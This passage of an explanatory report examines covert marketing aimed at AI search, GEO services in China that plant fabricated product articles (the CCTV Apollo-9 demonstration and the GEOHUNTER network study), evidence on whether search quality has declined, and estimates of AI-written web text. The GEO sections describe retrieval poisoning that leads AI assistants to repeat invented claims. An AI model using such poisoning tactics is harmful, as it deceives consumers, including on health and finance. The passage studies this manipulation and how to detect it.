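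Moderators reported most of the other cases. Maya Adivi, who moderates a large skincare subreddit, told The Verge about an agency that claimed to have "hijacked" the forum to promote an unknown Korean beauty brand and rank on Google. She deleted the thread the agency had used. Moderators of the music forum r/indieheads found four accounts within a week that they believe belonged to record labels, because the accounts had posted only about those labels' artists. They then set up a scheme that lets labels post under their own names, and dozens have joined. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reports that r/biohackers moderators banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy after sellers had covertly promoted both, which also stopped people with a genuine interest from starting discussions.

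A single comment gives moderators little evidence. Dan, a weight-loss forum moderator who gave The Verge only a first name, looks for comments that use a product's exact name and sound like its advertising, since someone who has just bought a smartwatch may not mention the brand. An account's history can provide more evidence. One user repeatedly praised the same brand of skin spray, including in threads about unrelated products. Readers noticed and a moderator acted, but nobody established who ran the account.

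Marketers can hide this pattern too. PYMNTS reports that some use accounts with long, ordinary-looking histories or pay real people to post. Reddit now lets users hide their past posts, and according to PPC Land's *Reddit at 21*, moderators have seen bot farms use this. Adivi has become more suspicious of all small brands, which hurts honest ones that once found their first customers on such forums.

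The known cases of coordinated posting are probably the clumsier ones, and nobody has a good estimate of how many go unnoticed. Reddit says it catches about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day. Media Marketing's *Reddit's problem is no longer ordinary spam but marketing written for chatbots* reports that Reddit attributes a rise in detections to more precise tools, not necessarily to more spam.

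Vijeh tried to measure the problem from outside, using 51,129 comments from six subreddits about knives. The 5% of accounts that mentioned brands most wrote 11.3% of the brand mentions in threads where people asked what to buy, against 7.9% expected by chance. For one brand, the figure was 31% against 8%. However, those accounts were on average about as old as the accounts in a comparison group and had posted in as many subreddits. They could belong to paid promoters who maintain them well, or to people who really like one brand of knife.

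### The Apollo-9 wristband

In its consumer-rights broadcast of March 15, 2026, China's CCTV demonstrated the whole process with an invented smart wristband, the Apollo-9. An industry insider bought a program called the Liqing GEO Optimization System from an online shop and typed in the wristband's supposed features, including "quantum entanglement sensing" and a "black hole-level" battery. According to the text of the report on Huanqiu, the program wrote more than ten promotional articles, with made-up customer feedback and a rating that put the wristband first in its industry. It then published two of them through accounts the insider had prepared.

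Two hours later, the insider asked an AI model what the Apollo-9 was like. The model repeated the invented features and recommended the wristband for older people, relying on just one of the articles. This result did not depend on agreement among many voices, because the question named a product that no other page on the web described. More worryingly, China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026) reports that after three days, several AI services recommended the Apollo-9 without being asked about it by name.

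This television demonstration included no comparison group and no count of failed attempts. ByteDance said such systems did not affect its chatbot, Doubao, and Alibaba said they did not affect the core reasoning of its Qwen model (Cheng, 2026, *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*). But some users were still getting recommendations for the wristband a day after the broadcast (The Star, 2026, *When 'poisoned' AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers*).

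The Star also describes a real customer, a boiler maker in Qingdao that bought a six-month package from a GEO firm. The firm used AI to write articles around phrases buyers search for and posted them through thousands of accounts. During those months, the boiler maker came top when people asked AI assistants to recommend a boiler brand. According to China Media Project, a three-month subscription to such services costs 3,600 to 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,765). One provider claimed more than 200 clients in a year and guaranteed a place in the top three on any AI platform.

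### How copied titles and timing expose a network

An article recommending a boiler can be fluent and even accurate without revealing that its author recommended forty other companies that month. In *GEOHUNTER*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for connections between accounts. The researchers, from UCLA and Georgia Tech, invented a company and paid a GEO vendor for two articles promoting it. The articles appeared on Bilibili, a Chinese video platform that also hosts articles, and on the news platform 360kuai.

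These two articles are the only ones in the study that the researchers knew for certain to be paid. From the two accounts that had published them, the researchers worked outwards. They collected the accounts' other articles, used a language model to pick out little-known brands from the titles, and searched for more accounts that had written about those brands. They counted an account as part of the network if it had been active since 2025 and showed at least one of three signs:

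- It had promoted at least two of the brands.
- Its titles for a brand matched, or nearly matched, another account's titles for that brand.
- It had posted about a brand within a day of at least two other accounts.

They then searched the new accounts' titles for more brands and repeated the process. They also extended it to Baijiahao, a publishing platform owned by the search company Baidu.

The third sign works because such coincidences are rare. Suppose three gardeners who don't know each other write about the Verdano hose once a year, each on a random day. The chance that the second and third both post within a day of the first is (3/365)², or about 1 in 15,000. Real people do sometimes post together, for example when a famous company launches a product, so the researchers left well-known brands out of their searches.

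The researchers found 3,755 accounts. They collected articles from 2,016 of them and excluded 31 genuine news outlets. The remaining 1,985 accounts had published 466,357 articles that the researchers classified as paid placements, an average of 235 each.

Nearly all of these classifications are inferences. Only 11% of the placements name an identified client in the title, and the researchers classified the rest from typical wording, a machine-learning classifier and the account's history. A human checker agreed with the labels on 89% of 153 Bilibili articles, which is only moderate agreement after allowing for chance.

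The evidence on accounts is weaker than the rule's score suggests. In a sample of 72 accounts that a person had checked, 92.3% of those the rule accepted belonged to the network, but accepting every account would have scored 90.3%, because 65 of the 72 belonged to it. The rule wrongly accepted five of the seven ordinary accounts. Its threshold of promoting two brands is low enough that a hobbyist who reviews hoses could meet it. Shared clients also don't prove that one company runs the network, since a brand can hire several agencies. However, the researchers estimate that they found only about two thirds of the Bilibili accounts that their method could reach, so the network may well be larger.

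The evidence of coordination is much stronger. For the typical little-known brand on Bilibili, other accounts posted about the brand in 61.5% of the weeks when a given account was active. When the researchers shifted each account's weeks at random, the figure was 29.4%. They had selected some accounts for same-day posting, but the result held when they excluded accounts selected only for that reason. One title, for a top-ten list of anti-wrinkle products, appeared 751 times on 215 accounts. The researchers found 363 pairs of accounts on different platforms that shared at least five titles, and half of the copies within these pairs appeared within 32 minutes of the original.

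The accounts were hardly meant to attract human readers. The median network account on Bilibili had 9 followers, compared with 913 for the genuine news outlets there. One account with a news-style name had published 915 placements for 44 clients but had only three followers. More than two thirds of the main Bilibili accounts published a placement as their first article. These articles only have to be found by a search system, whereas a covert marketer on Reddit needs votes and replies from people.

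On the main Bilibili accounts, listicles rose from 16% of placements in 2024 to 57% in 2025, as Chinese AI assistants were adding web search. Most of the increase came from new accounts, while established ones changed little. A typical title asks which brand of liver-support tablets is best, and the article ranks the client first. Almost all of the little-known clients sell ordinary goods and services, but 17% of their placements are for health products and 14% are for financial services, where bad advice can do real harm.

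Filters that look for suspicious wording would have trouble keeping up with campaigns that change their titles and formats. After CCTV's broadcast, which used ranked lists as its example, the share of placements with rankings in their titles fell on the main Bilibili accounts, from 50% in December 2025 to 18% the following September, but the number of accounts publishing placements each month did not fall. One bicycle brand's placements changed within days. In early September 2026, 71 of its 80 new placements used other formats, including articles that warned readers about misleading rankings and then explained the brand's "real" standing. Most of the accounts behind them had already posted for the brand, so anyone tracking accounts could still have recognised the campaign.

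### How far the network reached into AI answers

Tang and colleagues tested whether AI search used these articles by asking nine services, including ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Baidu's Wenxin, nine product questions, mostly three times each. They could retrieve 1,580 of the distinct pages cited in the answers, and used three increasingly broad definitions to trace them to the network.

| A cited page counts if | All nine services | Wenxin | ChatGPT |
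|---|---|---|---|
| a network account published it | 4.5% | 18% | 0% |
| or it copies a network title or carries a network account's byline | 7.2% | 22% | 0% |
| or it merely names the client | 20% | 38% | 16% |

The 20% is an upper limit for these questions, because it includes genuine articles about the clients. The 4.5% leaves out copies on other sites but includes a few pages by genuine news outlets. Without those pages, it falls to 3.9%. Wenxin's figures are high because it often cites Baijiahao, which Baidu also owns. For ChatGPT, the researchers found no page they could link to the network by its author or title. They tested it through an API with models from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about the current app.

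In a second test, they took 14 clients with long-running campaigns and asked eight of the services for recommendations in each client's product category. The client appeared in 52% of the answers and a leading brand in the same category appeared in 68%. The 334 answers came from only 14 questions, so like the ten forum comments, they are not independent. Once the researchers allowed for this, the difference between clients and leading brands was not statistically significant.

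The researchers cannot tell whether the paid articles are the reason a little-known brand appears in half of all answers, because they did not compare the clients with similar brands that had no paid articles, and some clients also had genuine press coverage. They chose the questions because the network had targeted them, and phrased them like the network's own titles, so the percentages do not describe ordinary questions to AI search.

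Clients with more placements also did not appear in more answers, either among these 14 or in a separate test of 40 others. The answers named the client at least 79% of the time in five product categories, and at most 17% of the time in four, including cat food. Perhaps a few articles are enough where little else has been written, while even thousands have no effect where there are many good sources. The study cannot show whether this is the reason, but its results fit poorly with a guaranteed place in the top three.

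AI services can treat the same claim differently, as they did with the bicycle brand. Since June 2024, 188 accounts had published 1,185 placements for it, many calling it the "king" of road-bike makers. Wenxin repeated the title in two of three answers, while Google's AI Overviews gave it to an established rival and attributed the brand's claim to commercial promotion. The services also did fairly well when a client had an official record. When the researchers asked whether a stock-advice firm was reliable, 19 of 25 answers mentioned that a regulator had penalised it, although five of the 25 cited a network article in its defence.

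## Has web search become less useful?

People keep running content farms, link networks and paid accounts, so they evidently think the work is profitable, but this does not show whether searchers are worse off than they were five or ten years ago. The complaint that Google has got worse combines three claims, and each needs different evidence.

The claim that results contain more spam is the easiest to check, because a researcher can run the same queries every few weeks and count the spam. It is harder to check whether results have become less useful, because that depends on whether people find good answers and how long it takes them. A searcher whose top result is an honest test of garden hoses loses little if results eight to fifteen are junk. A direct test would give two groups the same questions, have one group search results saved ten years ago and the other search today's, and compare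 their answers, but nobody seems to have published one. A pollster can learn whether searchers are less satisfied only by asking them the same question year after year, and even then the answers may reflect advertising or dislike of the company that runs the engine.

### A year of searches for the best product

Bevendorff and colleagues carried out the main study of search spam over time. They collected their data between August 2022 and September 2023, before Google adopted its current spam policies or made AI-written summaries a standard part of its results.

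The researchers built their queries from two public lists of product categories, one of them Google's own. They removed things that people rarely look up reviews for, such as crops and aeroplanes, and added "best" before each remaining category. This gave them 7,392 queries, ranging from "best headphones" to "best anvils". They saved the top 20 unpaid results for each query on August 24, 2022, and then about every two weeks from late October until September 19, 2023. They searched Bing and DuckDuckGo directly, and reached Google through Startpage, a privacy service that passes on Google's results. DuckDuckGo's results were extremely similar to Bing's, so the three engines provide little more than two independent cases.

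For comparison, the researchers ran the same queries on ChatNoir, a research search engine that ranks pages with the word-matching formula BM25. ChatNoir searched ClueWeb22, a collection of 200 million popular web pages. The researchers also measured 79 million English pages from ClueWeb22 to see what web pages look like when no search engine has selected them.

The researchers counted a page as using affiliate marketing if at least one of its links fit the patterns of nine large affiliate networks. They counted it as a review if its headings contained phrases such as "top picks" or "we've tested". This rule matched human judgement on 79% of a test sample. They also sorted the most frequent sites by hand.

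| | Google | Bing | DuckDuckGo | Plain BM25 engine | Whole collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pages with affiliate links | 29% | 42% | 41% | 18% | 2.35% |
| Pages that look like reviews | 54% | 59% | 59% | 39% | 7% |
| Frequent sites that are spam | 9% | 23% | 31% | 3% | |
| Frequent sites that are content farms | 16% | 15% | 15% | 10% | |
| Frequent sites with genuine product tests | 2% | 3% | 5% | 0% | |

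All the commercial engines returned affiliate pages more often than the plain engine did, and at least twelve times as often as such pages occur in the collection. But the shares of spam sites are probably higher than a searcher would have noticed, because spam sites usually vanished quickly, and a site listed for two weeks counts as much in these rows as a magazine that stayed all year.

Every page the researchers inspected that had more than 100 affiliate links came from a spam site. Spam sites often started with seemingly legitimate reviews and later switched to pages of product listings copied from Amazon.

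### How much of the difference is spam?

Bevendorff and colleagues chose product reviews because they considered these particularly vulnerable. Someone who searches for "best anvils" wants the kind of page that earns commissions, so the percentages are weak evidence about searches for a bus timetable or measles symptoms. An affiliate link alone is also a poor sign of spam. Wirecutter, the New York Times's product-testing site, earns commissions, but the researchers classed it as an authentic review site.

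An engine that is better at finding reviews will also return more affiliate links. If affiliate links appeared only on reviews, dividing the first row of the table by the second would give the share of reviews that have them: about 54% on Google, 46% on the plain engine and 34% in the whole collection. By this measure, Google's excess over the plain engine shrinks from 61% to 16%. The estimate is rough, because other pages also have affiliate links and the rule for identifying reviews is imperfect, but it suggests that much of Google's excess comes from finding the reviews the searcher asked for. This explains less of Bing's excess, since the estimated share of its reviews with affiliate links is 71%.

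The results with the most affiliate links follow the same pattern. About 5% of Google's results had more than 40 affiliate links, compared with 4% for the plain engine and 10% for Bing.

Bevendorff and colleagues also averaged the number of affiliate links on all the pages at each of the 20 ranking positions, and found a correlation of −0.99 between position and these averages. Averaging removes most of the variation between pages, so the correlation does not show that affiliate links almost determine a page's ranking.

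For most of the study, Google's results had about 0.2 fewer affiliate links with each step down the page. Suppose the link counts of single pages at any one position typically differ from their average by about 8 (the standard deviation). The correlation between position and link count across single pages would then be only about −0.14, and position would account for 2% of the variation in link counts. Averaging 7,392 such pages at each position would strengthen the correlation to about −0.997. The researchers warn against drawing conclusions about individual pages from their chart, and they could not predict a page's rank from affiliate links alone.

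On average, higher-ranked pages were also longer, easier to read and more repetitive. Bevendorff and colleagues treat the repetition as a sign of low quality, but nobody in the study rated how helpful the pages were. *Does Search Engine Optimization come along with high-quality content?* (2023) comes closer to measuring quality, with a user study of health websites. Its main result, as Bevendorff and colleagues summarise it, was that people saw less expertise in pages that were more optimised. People can misjudge expertise, and the comparison covers one subject at one time.

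### What changed during the year

Affiliate spam on Google fell somewhat. The researchers tracked the number of affiliate links that only one result in twenty exceeded. On Google, this number dropped sharply after September 2022, following two ranking updates, and again after updates in February and April 2023. Affiliate pages slowly regained ground between updates. In the last two rounds of searches, the difference between neighbouring positions shrank from about 0.2 affiliate links to 0.07, so Google may have begun to rank some affiliate pages lower. The study ended too early to show whether this lasted.

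Only one round of searches preceded the two updates with the largest effect, so the size of Google's improvement depends heavily on that round. Bing's figure rose until about January 2023, then fell by almost 70% between February and August, though it remained high. Bevendorff and colleagues could not tell whether Bing had acted against spam or had benefited because sites that lost their Google traffic shut down.

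Their evidence of decline is that vocabulary became less varied on all three engines. They measured variety by dividing the number of different words on a page by the total number of words. This ratio falls as a page gets longer, even if the writing is equally good. Suppose a hose review has 1,000 words, of which 420 are different, giving a ratio of 0.42. If the writer adds 1,000 words about five more hoses, most of them will repeat words already used. If the addition introduces 200 new words, the ratio falls to 0.31, even though the longer review tells the reader more.

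The researchers do not report correcting the ratio of different words to total words for text length. Their chart of the change over time shows that only one page in twenty had a ratio above around 0.9, a level that only a very short text can reach. Some of the fall in the ratio could mean that engines returned fewer nearly empty pages, so it is weak evidence that reviews got worse.

Bevendorff and colleagues concluded that search engines and spammers were in a constant struggle, with spam entering and leaving the results as each side adjusted. On affiliate spam, the main subject of both the study and the headlines about it, Google and Bing had improved since the first round. The press, however, reported a simple decline. 404 Media ran the headline *Google Search Really Has Gotten Worse, Researchers Find* above a quotation about how many high-ranking reviews use affiliate marketing, which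 does not show a change over time. TechSpot wrote that all three engines "are now showing lower-quality results".

Later measurements of result quality are scarce. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) scored the quality of the websites in Google's results over several rounds of searches. During that time, Google completed three broad ranking updates and two spam updates, and average quality hardly changed. Google had put banners above the results of some searches to warn users that the results might be poor. By the third round it had apparently dropped these banners, but many of the same searches still returned low-quality sites, which the average doesn't show. He and Govindan also counted AI-written sites in Bing's results in 2025, but a single count can't show a trend.

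### What searchers report

Americans viewed search engines very favourably in the early 2010s. In a Pew Research Center survey (2012), 55% of search users said the quality of their results had improved over time, and only 4% said it had got worse.

In June 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 45,450 American adults whether search engines had got better or worse over the past year at providing the information they wanted. If its six percentages follow the usual order, from "much better" to "don't know", 46% thought search had improved and 16% thought it had got worse. By early 2025, 42% of people in a survey by the publisher Vox Media said Google Search was becoming less useful (Search Engine Land, *Survey: 42% of people say Google Search is becoming less useful*). The surveys asked different questions about different periods, so the numbers don't form a trend, but unfavourable answers seem to have become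 more common.

The American Customer Satisfaction Index (ACSI), which uses customer surveys to score companies from 0 to 100, has rated Google since 2002, so its data are more consistent over time. Search Engine Land's *Survey: User satisfaction with Google grows in 2024* reports that Google scored 86 in 2008 and 2009, fell to a low of 75 in 2022, and recovered to 80 in 2023 and 81 in 2024. According to ACSI's *TikTok Dances to Social Media Lead, While Google Tightens Grip on Search* (2024), every search engine it tracks held its score or improved that year.

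American users were less satisfied with Google in 2024 than in 2009, but more satisfied than in 2022. Satisfaction rose while Bevendorff and colleagues observed a fall in affiliate spam, and while complaints about Google were common online. Neither coincidence proves much, because many other things changed in those years.

ACSI's scores are a limited guide to the quality of search results. ACSI's *Search Engines and Information* lists ten aspects of search that customers rate, including loading speed, privacy and the quality of the mobile app, but none covers whether the results are relevant or true. ACSI also surveys only customers, so people who have given up on Google no longer lower its score.

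Some people say that searching takes more effort, as well as being less satisfying. Search Engine Land mentions another survey in which 54% of respondents said they looked through more search results than five years earlier. Of the surveys, this one comes closest to measuring usefulness, but few people can accurately remember how many results they read five years ago.

Technical users seem especially unhappy. The programmer Dan Luu writes that most of the technology workers in his network think Google is significantly worse than it was ten years ago, citing polls on three social networks. He gives the example of a search for "youtube downloader", where content farms crowd out yt-dlp, the free program the searcher probably wants. Others in the same circles think the complaints are overblown. Luu suspects they are so used to working around bad software that they no longer notice doing it. If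 so, surveys would understate the decline. However, his polls covered a programmer's followers, a small group with unusual needs.

Complaints about irrelevant results are also old. Search Engine Land's *89% Find Search Engines Do Good Job Finding Information* describes an earlier poll, published when bloggers were already writing that Google had got worse. Although 89% said search engines did a good job, 70% said their bigger problem was too much irrelevant material, and 13% said it was not finding what they needed.

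Search results have changed since then. Pew Research Center's *Google announces changes to search* reports that in August 2025, 65% of American adults said they had at least sometimes come across AI-written summaries in search results. Of those, a fifth found the summaries extremely or very useful, and 6% trusted them a lot. Users of AI assistants don't seem happier than users of search engines. ACSI's *As AI Use Grows, Americans Worry About Losing Human Interaction* (2026) gives six assistants, including ChatGPT and Gemini, a combined score of 73, compared with 80 for search engines two years earlier.

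### Comparisons without the logo

A search engine's reputation can affect how people judge its results, so some tests hide the brand. In 2020, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) collected several such tests in *Appendix I: search quality and economies of scale*.

Google regularly has human raters score unbranded results for random searches from its logs. It submitted 98 American tests from 2017 to 2020, and it beat Bing in all of them, by an average of 7.3 percentage points. To show what such a gap means, Google said that removing every Wikipedia page from its results would lower its score by 0.6 points, which is about a twelfth of its average lead over Bing.

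Ordinary users noticed much less. When Google asked 200 British consumers to compare its results with Bing's side by side, they judged the results about the same for 77% of queries, preferred Google's for 21% and preferred Bing's for 1.5%. In Microsoft's own comparison in late 2019, Google's lead over Bing shrank from 42% against 23% when users could see the brands to 37% against 35% when they couldn't. Each company did better in its own test than in the other's. In another survey that Google submitted, nearly half of the people shown a Bing or Yahoo page without a logo thought it was Google's.

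These tests compare engines with each other and do not show whether either had declined, because both could have got worse together. If most people see little difference between two engines side by side, they may also fail to notice a slow decline over several years. Their survey answers about whether Google has got worse may then depend a good deal on what they have heard about it.

### Google can afford to get worse

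A search engine whose results got worse would normally lose users. Google still handles more than 90% of general searches in Britain, and no traditional rival has grown much relative to it for at least fifteen years, according to the CMA's *Strategic market status investigation into Google's general search services* (2025). This would be good evidence that users are satisfied if most of them could realistically switch, but the CMA attributes Google's lasting position partly to agreements that make it hard for other engines to reach users, and to advantages in data and advertising.

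The US antitrust case produced more direct evidence. In 2024, a federal court ruled that Google had illegally kept its monopoly in search. Google did this through exclusive distribution agreements, according to *Memorandum Opinion*, a later document in the case. The court relied partly on an internal Google study, which found that the company could make its search results worse without losing revenue, according to Jenner & Block's *Client Alert*. Google also admitted that it changed its product without worrying that users might leave.

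The internal study examined what would happen if search quality fell, and the court used it to establish Google's market power. Commentators sometimes treat it as proof that Google did make search worse, but it shows only that Google had little financial reason to fear a decline in quality. It does not show that quality actually fell.

An independent experiment supports the idea that users put up with worse results. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,354 American desktop users and installed a browser extension that recorded their searches. They offered some Google users $10 to use Bing for two weeks. For part of this group, the extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's unpaid results, so the top-ranked one appeared last on the page.

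Participants rated Bing's relevance and overall quality significantly lower. Yet reversing the order of results reduced Bing's share of searches by only 3.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.9 points, so the true effect could be zero or as large as 9 points. The participants were better educated and richer than average, and phone users may behave differently. Still, if people tolerate results in reverse order, their continued use of a search engine is very weak evidence of how good its results are.

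### Explanations other than spam

Search could also feel worse because it has more advertising. In another YouGov (2023) question from the same day in June, about 60% of American adults thought search engines had increased the share of sponsored results and about 5% thought they had reduced it, again assuming the percentages are in their usual order. Bevendorff and colleagues left advertisements out of their study, so their figures would not show an increase in ads at the top of the page.

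But there is little evidence that advertising drives people away. ACSI's satisfaction rating for the amount of advertising on search sites rose from 77 in 2023 to 79 in 2024, though it was tied for the lowest of the ten aspects it measured. Allcott and colleagues removed most ads from Bing for some participants and could not detect an effect on how much they used it. As with the reversed results, people may dislike ads but stay anyway.

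Search results may also have become worse because useful information has moved to places that search engines can't reach. If owners of the Verdano hose discuss its leaks in a private chat group, no crawler can index the conversation, and Google's results for the hose will be worse even if nobody publishes any spam. It is hard to measure how much useful material has moved this way, because outsiders can't see it either.

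Surveys show that many people look for products outside search engines. In the CMA's *Mobile Consumer Survey* (2025), 39% of the 2,851 British smartphone users said they most often used a shopping website or app when they wanted to buy something, while 88% most often used a search app or browser for simple facts. People thus go elsewhere most readily for product searches, where Bevendorff and colleagues found so much affiliate content. The CMA asked these questions only once, so the survey doesn't show whether people have been leaving search engines, or whether spam is the reason.

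Marissa Mayer, an early Google employee who later ran Yahoo, blames the web. Search Engine Roundtable's *Poll Shows SEOs Split* quotes her argument that Google is "just a window onto the web", so the real question is why the web is getting worse. Her argument has some merit. Axios' *The end of the internet's golden age* (2026) describes publishers and review sites competing for visibility while search sends them fewer clicks. A site with fewer visitors has less money to test products, which can leave search engines with fewer good reviews to return.

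Google, however, picks 20 pages out of thousands, so a larger supply of bad ones need not harm the results as long as good ones exist and the engine can recognise them. The rises and falls in Bevendorff and colleagues' data followed Google's updates within weeks, much faster than the web as a whole could have changed. Google therefore affects how much spam people see, even if it can't control how much they publish.

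People's opinion of search may also depend on their opinion of technology companies. Axios cites Gallup polls in which the share of Americans with high confidence in large technology companies fell from 32% in 2020 to 24% in 2025. Someone who has come to distrust Google may judge the same results more harshly. But ACSI's satisfaction score for Google rose six points between 2022 and 2024, so general distrust can't explain all of the change in satisfaction in those years.

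Search may also seem less useful because people expect more of it. A person who now gets direct answers from an AI assistant may find a page of links tedious, though the same page would have pleased them in 2009. No survey here separates rising expectations from falling quality, but Allcott and colleagues' experiment shows how strongly expectations can affect people's judgement of a search engine. Google users who accepted payment to try Bing for two weeks raised their rating of its quality by 0.6 standard deviations. After the payments ended, a third of them chose to keep Bing, and 66% of those who did said it had been better than they expected.

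## How much of the web is now written by AI, and is that text worse?

Estimates of how much of the web is written by AI range from a tenth to a half, mostly because researchers count different things. A count of all web pages includes many published before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so it gives a much lower figure than a count of new articles.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of the pages in Common Crawl in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited. A Pew Research Center study of the same archive, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), found signs of AI in only 10% of English pages. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) covers only newly published websites, and *AI Now Writes as Many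 Online Articles as Humans*, a report by the marketing agency Graphite, covers only new articles. He and Govindan studied the owners of AI-written sites and also estimated how common such sites are.

| Study | What it counts | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in any language with at least 500 characters of main text | August 2026 | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
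| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages with a date after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published English websites | First half of 2025 | about 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, if mostly AI-written | Early 2026 | 50% |
| He and Govindan | New English sites, if nearly all their prose is AI-written | January–July 2026 | 20.9% |

He and Govindan date each site by its earliest page in their sample, so their 20.9% covers sites that were probably new. Their Common Crawl sample starts in 2020, and 7.3% of its 117,069 sites were mostly AI-written. They don't count human writing that a model has only polished as AI-written, though most of the other studies do.

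The 35% figure covers only pages with a publication date in their code. According to the methodology of Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, these make up 10% to 15% of pages. News stories and blog posts are probably more likely to have a date than homepages or shop pages. Search Engine Journal attributes most of the gap between Pew's 10% and Graphite's 50% to differences in their samples, because people use AI to write articles much more than forum threads or category pages.

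In Graphite's data, the share of new articles written mostly by AI rose to 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release, reached almost 50% in early 2025, and has stayed there since. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) treats this plateau as a sign that AI has not taken over the web. But AI's share of the whole web can keep growing even if its share of new pages stays the same. Suppose a web of 100 human-written pages loses 20 random pages a year and gains 20 new ones, half of them AI-written. It would have 10 AI-written pages after one year, 18 after two and about 24 after three.

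Growth slows in this example, but Visokay and colleagues found that it sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 to 8.1 points a year since then. Some acceleration is expected, because AI wrote few of the new pages at the start of 2023. The rest may come from pages that Graphite leaves out, such as product descriptions, or from errors in either study.

### How detector errors change the count

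All of these figures depend on AI detectors, which flag some human text by mistake and miss some AI text. A detector's sensitivity is the share of AI-written pages that it flags. Its specificity is the share of human-written pages that it correctly leaves alone. If *p* is the true share of AI-written pages, then

flagged share = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for *p* gives a correction for both errors:

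*p* = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector catches 80% of AI-written pages (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99% of human-written ones (its specificity). If it flags 10% of all pages, the true AI-written share is (0.10 − 0.01)/(0.80 − 0.01), or 11.4%. Out of 1,000 pages, AI wrote 114 and people wrote 886. The detector catches 91 of the AI-written pages and wrongly flags 9 of the human-written ones, for a total of 100. If specificity were only 95%, the same 10% would mean a true share of 6.7%. Because most pages are human-written, even a low error rate on them produces many false alarms.

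Researchers can estimate how often a detector wrongly flags human writing by running it on web pages from before ChatGPT, since nearly all of those it flags must be human-written. Visokay and colleagues did this with 30 Common Crawl archives from 2019 to 2021. Their main detector was an open model from Pangram Labs, which they had set to flag 1% of human-written test texts. It flagged 4.5% of the old English pages and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. The false alarms were concentrated on particular sites, so page templates may have caused many of them.

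Sensitivity is harder to measure, because nobody has a large collection of ordinary web pages known to be AI-written. Researchers use test texts instead, and the results vary. The open Pangram model caught between 66% and 100% of AI text in English test sets not used in its training, but only 36% of AI text in other languages.

A detector's sensitivity can also fall quickly as language models change. He and Govindan use a detector called Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models. Very predictable text probably came from a model, but the method also flagged a site that hosts the Bible, which models have seen many times in training. Binoculars makes many mistakes on single pages, so the researchers combine the scores of several pages from each site. They remove menus and repeated passages, then give the spread of the scores to a classifier trained on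 human-written sites from 2014 and on copies of such sites with text rewritten by a language model. The method missed about 15% of AI-written test sites when it used one page per site, and 1.5% when it used 15 pages.

In April 2025, He and Govindan made 45 sites with Wix's AI website builder, and their method, which uses the Binoculars detector, missed about 2% of them. After Wix overhauled the builder in September 2026, the researchers made 67 new sites with it, and the method missed them all. It also missed all their test sites written by several of the latest models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The measured share of new sites that were mostly AI-written peaked at 25.0% in the first half of 2025, and the researchers suspect that it then dipped because Binoculars can't detect text from newer models. Pangram's commercial detector identified all 67 Wix sites, but using it to classify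 100,000 sites would cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars.

Most of the other estimates rely on Pangram, which made the main detector in the studies by Visokay, Bestvater and Dolezal and their colleagues, and one of the three detectors that Graphite used. If Pangram's detectors share a blind spot, it affects several of these studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. However, Graphite's two other detectors, from Copyleaks and GPTZero, showed a similar trend. All three detectors wrongly flagged less than 2% of articles from before ChatGPT, and on average missed less than 2% of articles that Graphite generated with GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Graphite did not test AI-drafted articles that a person had edited.

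Changes in vocabulary and punctuation provide some evidence that does not depend on detectors. On pages published after ChatGPT's release, Bestvater and colleagues counted features that language models favour. Between early 2023 and early 2026, em dashes rose from 5.8 to 11.2 per 10,000 words, and words from a list including "delve" and "tapestry" rose from 11.9 to 26.0. These counts support the upward trend in AI-written text, but they can't be converted into a share of AI-written pages, because people may have picked up some of these habits from reading AI text. Researchers interviewed for Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) said a definitive count was impossible with the tools available.

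### Why two counts of the same archive disagree

Visokay and colleagues estimated that 32.8% of English-only pages were AI-written, more than three times the 10% that Bestvater and colleagues found a month earlier. Both teams drew random samples from Common Crawl and used the same open Pangram model, so neither the archive nor the choice of detector can explain the gap.

The largest known difference between the two studies is in which pages they counted. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text (about 80 English words), which removed 42% of pages over the whole period. Bestvater and colleagues kept such pages. If the excluded pages contained no AI text and English pages were excluded at the average rate, 32.8% of the longer pages would be about 19% of all English pages.

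Bestvater and colleagues also reported the share of pages their detector flagged, without correcting for errors. It flagged about 1% of pages in 2021, which suggests a specificity of about 99%. If its sensitivity was about 72%, roughly what Visokay and colleagues found on English test texts, the formula corrects 10% to just under 13%. That still leaves a gap of about six points.

Some of that gap may come from differences in which text the studies tested. Visokay and colleagues extracted the main text of each page, while Bestvater and colleagues gave the detector all the text in the page's body. On many pages this includes human-written or templated menus and footers, which could make AI text in the middle harder to detect. If this made the detector miss half of the AI-written pages, the corrected figure would rise to about 18%, and the gap would nearly disappear.

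Visokay and colleagues tried to reconcile the figures. They estimate that the detector would flag roughly 13% to 19% of all English pages if they had not extracted the main text first. The bottom of that range is three points above the Pew figure of 10%, although they write that the range brackets it. The teams also chose different thresholds for flagging a page. The Pew study's lower rate of false alarms suggests that its threshold was stricter in practice, so it may also have missed more AI text. This could explain a few points of the gap, but not all of it if the true figure is near the top of the range, and the rest remains unexplained.

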